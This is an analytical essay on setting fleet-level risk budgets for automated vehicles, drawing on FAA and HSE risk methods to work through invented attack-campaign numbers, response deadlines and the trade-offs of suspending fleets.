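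In opposing parts of the UN draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation criticised management requirements more broadly, arguing that regulating a company's processes "does not establish a safety performance floor" and depends on the judgement of the people involved. The Alliance was not asking for a fleet limit. But the defence of present practice relies heavily on these processes, and a company could follow all of them without calculating its largest plausible loss.

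The objection to numbers is weaker against a requirement to analyse what happens if an attack occurs, or to show that the company can stop one within a stated time. The European Commission took a step in this direction on 2 October 2026, when it proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. Britain separately suggested considering new requirements for cars whose expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

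Neither proposal has become a rule. In November, seven governments and blocs, including China, the European Union and the United States, asked for authority to prepare amendments. Under their timetable, the first set of drafts is due by January 2028 and the last by January 2029.

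## Proposals for fleet-level risk budgets

A fleet-level risk budget would limit how much harm a fleet-level failure could do, whereas a recovery plan like the one the European Commission has proposed would only prepare a company for the failure. Explicit proposals for such a budget are rare in automated driving, and the closest ones don't specify a number.

*Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper on assessing the risk of automated vehicles, lists deaths per year and severe accidents per year among the ways of stating acceptable risk, so yearly totals are familiar in this field. But a yearly total that is a long-run average can hide a large loss, just as a per-mile rate can.

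Another proposal sets deadlines instead of totals. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) would let NHTSA issue safety directives to every robotaxi operator at once. If one company's cars showed a dangerous behaviour, all the others would have to test for it, fix it and prove the fix by a set date. This would help against an attack that works on several companies' cars. Bauranov doesn't say how much harm would be acceptable before the deadline.

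### Why a good average may not be enough

Koopman, the safety engineer quoted earlier, and William Widen, a law professor, make the most developed case against relying on averages. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes automated overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children on marked crosswalks in school zones, hit by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but uses it to argue that the public would probably reject the cars even though they saved 30,000 lives a year.

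Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give a milder version in which deaths halve but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They conclude that a car should meet several separate requirements, such as being at least as safe as a human driver on average, not shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and not driving negligently. Doing very well on one requirement can't make up for failing another.

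The example supports adding a second limit alongside the average, but not necessarily a limit on large losses. The 10,000 children could die one at a time in unrelated crashes, and a fleet budget that covered only many deaths from one cause in a short period might not count them. The example also depends on a guess about how the public would react. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths could reply that saving 30,000 lives justifies some public anger.

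When discussing forecasts, Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it, and that a power cut could affect hundreds of cars at once. Either would undermine a forecast that treats failures as independent. They attribute the problem to every vehicle having the same computer driver. Their list of requirements does not include a maximum loss from one shared cause, but it would be easy to add.

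To set a fleet-level risk budget, carmakers would first have to add up the risks from individual hazards. Koopman and Widen write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the industry usually analyses each hazard separately and treats the car as safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require carmakers to calculate the total risk.

### How aviation limits the risk from a known defect

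Aviation regulators already calculate risk for whole fleets. When a defect turns up in airliners in service, engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate fleet risk and individual risk. Fleet risk is the number of deaths expected across all the affected planes if no fix is required. Individual risk is the probability, per flight hour, that the defect kills any one person on board. The method below comes from a draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*. The agency released a draft for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025).

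The formula for fleet risk is much like the campaign formula:

expected deaths = failures per flight hour × hours flown per plane per day × planes × days × chance that a failure causes an accident × share of people on board who die × people on board.

The handbook gives guideline values for both kinds of risk.

| Decision | Fleet risk | Individual risk per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Does the defect need a mandatory fix? | 3 expected deaths over the remaining life of the fleet | 1 in 10 million |
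| How much risk is acceptable until the fix is complete? | 3 expected deaths, or 1 if the defect has already caused a catastrophic accident | Consider urgent action above 1 in 1 million, and no passenger flights above 1 in 100,000 |

On a plane with 150 people, the FAA's limit of three expected deaths corresponds to a 2% chance of one crash that kills everyone. For planes that carry fewer people, the handbook sets the limit at 0.02 expected crashes of this kind. If it limited only deaths, a defect in a small plane could cause more crashes than the same defect in a large one before anyone had to fix it.

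One of the handbook's examples is a faulty capacitor in a passenger entertainment system. The planes have had nine short circuits in 8.64 million flight hours. At that rate, the fleet can expect about 8.8 more over its remaining 33 years, and 0.9 during the two years that a repair would take. Suppose that one short circuit in 50 leads to a crash that kills 150 people. The individual risk is then about 1 in 48 million per flight hour, only a fifth of the guideline. But the fleet risk is 26 expected deaths, almost nine times its guideline. An engineer who looked only at the individual risk might leave the defect alone.

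The same calculation gives a repair deadline of about 815 days, when the fleet would reach three expected deaths, so a two-year repair is just fast enough. If one plane had already crashed, the limit would be one expected death, and the deadline would be 272 days.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has similar guidance for aircraft design on reaction time, meaning how long planes may keep flying with a known defect. *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*, a set of slides about this guidance, describes the aim as keeping safety adequate after someone finds a defect and limiting the extra risk to a small fraction of the aircraft's life. The basic model assumes a constant failure rate, so the extra risk to a plane is approximately the rate multiplied by the hours flown. In an invented example, an allowance of one accident per 10,000 planes would let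 each plane fly for 100 hours with a defect that causes one accident per million hours, or for 1,000 hours with a defect one-tenth as dangerous.

Both regulators begin the calculation once somebody finds a defect, so they don't need to predict every defect in advance. A car regulator could do the same with attacks. If researchers showed that a printed pattern fools a certain fleet, the regulator could treat it as a known defect and set a deadline, even if nobody had used the pattern to cause harm. The main difficulty is estimating the failure rate, because the regulator would have no incidents to count for an unused attack, whereas FAA engineers can count nine short circuits.

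The FAA's guidelines are also advisory. The board that decides on a fix can consider other factors and its confidence in the numbers, although risk is supposed to come first.

### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Regulators of chemical plants often use an F-N curve, a graph that shows, for each number N, how many accidents a year kill N or more people. They can draw a limit on the same graph and require the curve to stay below it.

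Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published one point on such a limit in 2001. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 years. This criterion applies to a whole major industrial activity, such as a chemical site, a pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. It could apply to a whole fleet of cars in the same way.

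The HSE based the number on a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk to people living nearby, and after improvements ministers judged it just tolerable. The HSE warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit other kinds of accident, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

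The number can't simply be copied, because ordinary driving already exceeds the limit it implies. HSE guidance extends the 50-death point into a line that permits N deaths no more than 0.01/N times a year. For 16 deaths, the limit is once in 1,600 years, and the example fleet's 1-in-20 yearly chance of a campaign that kills 16 people is 80 times higher. But the limit for a single death would be once a century, and ordinary driving in the example fleet already kills one person a year. Human drivers would exceed this chemical-plant limit by even more, killing about two people a year over the same distance at the 2013 American rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

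A regulator could instead start from the fleet's own target of two deaths a year and draw a line with the same slope. The limit for 16 deaths would then be once in eight years, and the campaign would pass easily. The choice of starting point therefore changes the permitted frequency by a factor of 200. There is no mathematical way to choose between them, so, as with Canvey Island, someone with political authority would have to decide what loss is tolerable.

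The result would also depend on what counts as one event, as with the UN rules' test of unreasonable risk. An F-N curve shows a campaign as a large loss only if the regulator counts all its deaths as one event.

### A budget for one attack campaign

A budget for attacks can avoid the problem of frequency by assuming that an attack takes place and limiting the harm before the company stops it. Suppose a regulator tells the company that owns the example fleet to plan for a campaign at 20 sites. At each site 300 of its cars pass every day, the attack fools 90% of them, and one fooled car in 1,000 crashes. The regulator allows less than one expected crash in total. All these numbers are invented. The campaign formula gives

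20 × 300 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 5.4 crashes a day.

At 5.4 expected crashes per day, the fleet reaches one expected crash in about 4.4 hours, so the company has to stop the attack before then.

By that time, about 1,100 cars have passed an altered sign and 1,000 of them have misread it. The average wait for the first crash is also 4.4 hours, so a company that begins to investigate only after a crash will, on average, have used up its whole budget before it starts. It needs to detect the misreadings before one causes a crash.

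At each site, about 11 cars an hour would misread the sign, so the third misreading would come after 16 minutes on average. If the company's map shows a stop sign and three cars in a row fail to see it, software could flag the place automatically. A false sign is harder to flag because the map is little help. Flagging either problem would take longer at night, when fewer cars are on the road.

Past response times suggest that responding within 4.4 hours is demanding but not unrealistic. Waymo restricted driving on the day of its flooded-road event, but took nearly six hours to suspend service in the San Francisco blackout. In this example, responding the next day would mean about five crashes. Waiting 42 days for new software, the time it took after the work-zone entries in May 2026, would mean about 227 crashes.

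The deadline depends heavily on what the budget limits:

| Limit on one campaign | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| 5% chance of any crash | 14 minutes |
| One expected crash | 4.4 hours |
| 0.02 expected deaths | 9 hours |
| One expected death | 18.5 days |
| Three expected deaths | 56 days |

The last three rows assume that one crash in 100 kills one person. The FAA's guidelines are 0.02 for small planes and 3 for large ones. These are equivalent on a plane with 150 people, but for cars 0.02 gives a deadline of nine hours and 3 gives eight weeks. A regulator who borrowed "the aviation standard" would have to choose between them.

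One expected death is also roughly what the example fleet's yearly target leaves for attacks, since the target permits two deaths and ordinary driving accounts for one. With one campaign a year, the company could take 18 days to stop it and still meet its target. A budget of one crash is about 100 times stricter.

The result is just as sensitive to the share of fooled cars that crash, which is the least certain input. If one fooled car in 100 crashed, instead of one in 1,000, the company would have 27 minutes. If one in 10,000 crashed, it would have nearly two days. A company could otherwise meet the budget by assuming a low crash rate, so the regulator should publish the assumed campaign with the limit and revise it when staged tests give better figures.

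### Ways to gain time

A company can respond faster, or it can reduce the number of crashes per day, which gives it longer to respond. The next table shows the effect of several measures on the same 20-site campaign.

| Measure | What the attack does | Crashes per day | Time to one expected crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works equally on all 4,000 cars | 5.4 | 4.4 hours |
| New release on 5% of cars | Fails on the old release | 0.27 | 3.7 days |
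| New release on 5% of cars | Works half as often on the old release | 2.8 | 8.5 hours |
| At most 1,000 cars per release | Fails on the other three releases | 1.35 | 18 hours |
| At most 1,000 cars per release | Works half as often on the other three | 3.4 | 7 hours |
| Cars avoid 15 of the 20 sites after two hours | Works equally on all cars | 5.4, then 1.35 | 12 hours |

**Staged releases.** Putting new software on a few cars first has a statistical justification as well as a common-sense one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers an airliner type whose planes will eventually make many millions of flights. No amount of testing before certification can show that the software will complete all those flights without failing, but engineers can try to show that it will probably not fail in the first six months, when only a few planes are in service. Six months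 without a failure then help to justify the next six months with a larger fleet. Later researchers adapted this idea to automated vehicles under the name "confidence bootstrapping", according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

Staged rollouts work less well against attackers, because driving without attacks is poor evidence of how a release will handle them. The company would have to run test attacks on the first few cars. A small first stage limits the damage if the new release has a weakness that the old one lacked, but this protection ends once every car has the update, and an attacker can wait until then.

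**Caps and different perception versions.** Permanently capping the number of cars on each release would avoid that problem, but only if the releases perceive the world differently. In laboratory tests, adversarial patches often worked across versions of a detector, so four releases built on the same network would probably all misread the same sign. Even if the attack works half as often on the other three releases, a cap of 1,000 cars adds less than three hours to the deadline.

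Genuinely different versions of a perception system are expensive. Cui (2021), in *AI-Driven Methods for Resiliency and Security Assessment*, notes that even duplicating one complete driving system inside a car can be quite costly. A company with four perception versions would have to train, test and repair each of them, and each would gather experience more slowly. The versions would probably still share some mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs. Competition between companies currently provides little variety in the United States, where Waymo provides more than 95% of robotaxi rides, according to Bauranov.

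Local suspension, which means telling cars to avoid a suspicious place, doesn't depend on any difference between versions. One way to see its value is to count site-hours, the number of altered sites multiplied by the hours for which cars keep passing them. The budget of one crash allows about 89 site-hours. If all 20 sites stay active, the budget lasts 4.4 hours. If the company closes 15 sites to its cars after two hours, it has used 40 site-hours and has 49 left, which gives it nearly ten more hours to find the other five sites.

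Local suspension is probably the best first measure for altered signs, because signs don't move. It would be less effective against a pattern on a moving vehicle, or against someone who puts up new signs as fast as the company finds the old ones.

### Could a budget cost more lives than it saves?

The most serious objection is that a strict budget could keep safer cars off the road. Koopman and Widen describe a widely cited 2017 argument by Kalra and Groves that companies should deploy automated cars once they are even 10% safer than human drivers, because waiting would lead to more deaths. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that only large-scale use can show with high confidence how safe the cars are, so a regulator who insists on that confidence first will never allow large-scale use.

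On the example fleet's figures, the objection is right when a cap forces the company to park cars, because the cap then does more harm than good. Suppose a cap of 1,000 cars takes the other 3,000 off the road, and people drive the 150 million miles a year that those cars would have covered. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 0.5, about 0.9 more people die each year. The campaigns that the cap is meant to limit kill only 0.8 people a year on average, and the cap would not prevent all of those deaths.

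A rule about response time gives a different result. If the company suspends its whole fleet for one day and people drive instead, the extra driving causes about 0.003 deaths. The 20-site campaign causes about 0.05 deaths a day, roughly 17 times as many. Suspending the fleet for a day is therefore worthwhile if it ends the campaign a day sooner, but suspending it for a month for the same gain is not. Avoiding the 20 junctions does far less harm than suspending the fleet. The objection is a good reason to prefer deadlines and local measures to limits on fleet size.

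Both calculations assume that the cars are twice as safe as human drivers. Koopman and Widen argue that this comparison is often unfair, because new robotaxis have better safety equipment than the average car and may drive on safer roads. If the cars' real advantage is smaller, delay does less harm.

### Unknown frequencies and disputed weights

Critics can also object that nobody knows how often attacks will happen. The 4.4-hour deadline doesn't depend on attack frequency, but the amount of money worth spending to meet it does.

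Aviation offers only partial guidance. The FAA's draft handbook tells engineers to use their best estimate, then repeat the calculation with high and low values for one or two uncertain inputs, without deliberately inflating the risk to allow for uncertainty. That is sensible when the high and low values are fairly close together, but for attacks they might be once a year and once in 200 years. The US National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that, in the earlier version of the method, the FAA gave no explicit guidance on how decision-makers should account for uncertainty in the results.

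People also disagree about whether one accident that kills 20 people is worse than 20 accidents that kill one person each. Some F-N limits count the single accident as worse by lowering the permitted frequency more steeply as the number of deaths rises. The HSE's line is roughly neutral, because an accident with ten times as many deaths may happen a tenth as often. If the permitted frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths, that accident could happen only a hundredth as often. A 0.1% yearly chance of 200 deaths and a 1% yearly chance of 20 both average 0.2 deaths a year, but the first would count as ten times worse under the steeper rule.

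The HSE itself moved away from such weighting. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors of major hazard sites that recent research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and recommended expected deaths as the preferred measure. It also valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that companies facing the highest risks should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. On those figures, preventing the example fleet's average of 0.8 deaths a year from campaigns would be worth £1.3 million a year and would justify spending at most £13 million a year.

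A budget of one expected crash per campaign gives no extra weight to large numbers of deaths within the campaign. But if campaigns are very rare, the company may spend much more to prevent one death in a campaign than one in ordinary traffic. People who reject any special concern about large losses should therefore oppose a strict budget, or ask for one based on the best estimate of how often campaigns occur. Supporters of the strict budget can reply that this estimate is too unreliable to use, and that a count of deaths leaves out the wider disruption.

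### When stopping the cars is dangerous

The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan showed that a fleet that stops to avoid crashes can cause other harm. Koopman and Widen write that emergency crews in San Francisco had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that later rose to 74. They also describe a mass stranding that began when a concert overloaded the mobile network, although the cars stopped on a different street from the event.

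The budget should therefore limit stopped cars as well as crashes. Vivek and colleagues modelled the effect of hacked cars on Manhattan's streets and estimated that disruptive traffic jams start at about five stopped cars per kilometre of lane. Even a 4,000-car fleet could easily reach that density around a stadium or a busy station. A company can stay below it by letting cars finish their trips and park off the road, as long as they can drive there without passing an altered sign. This takes longer than stopping at once, so clearing the streets would use some of the 4.4 hours.

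A strict budget would also make the service easier to disrupt on purpose, because a poster that causes three misreadings could close a junction to the fleet. The disruption is small while the response stays local, since most cars can take another street. It is much larger if a few posters can trigger a citywide suspension, which in the example removes 548,000 miles of driving a day.

One answer is to keep the automatic response local and have people decide on wider suspensions, which they would order only if new sites appeared faster than staff could close the old ones. An attacker with enough posters could still force a wider suspension. To discourage this, the company could practise returning to service quickly, so that a suspension lasts hours rather than weeks.
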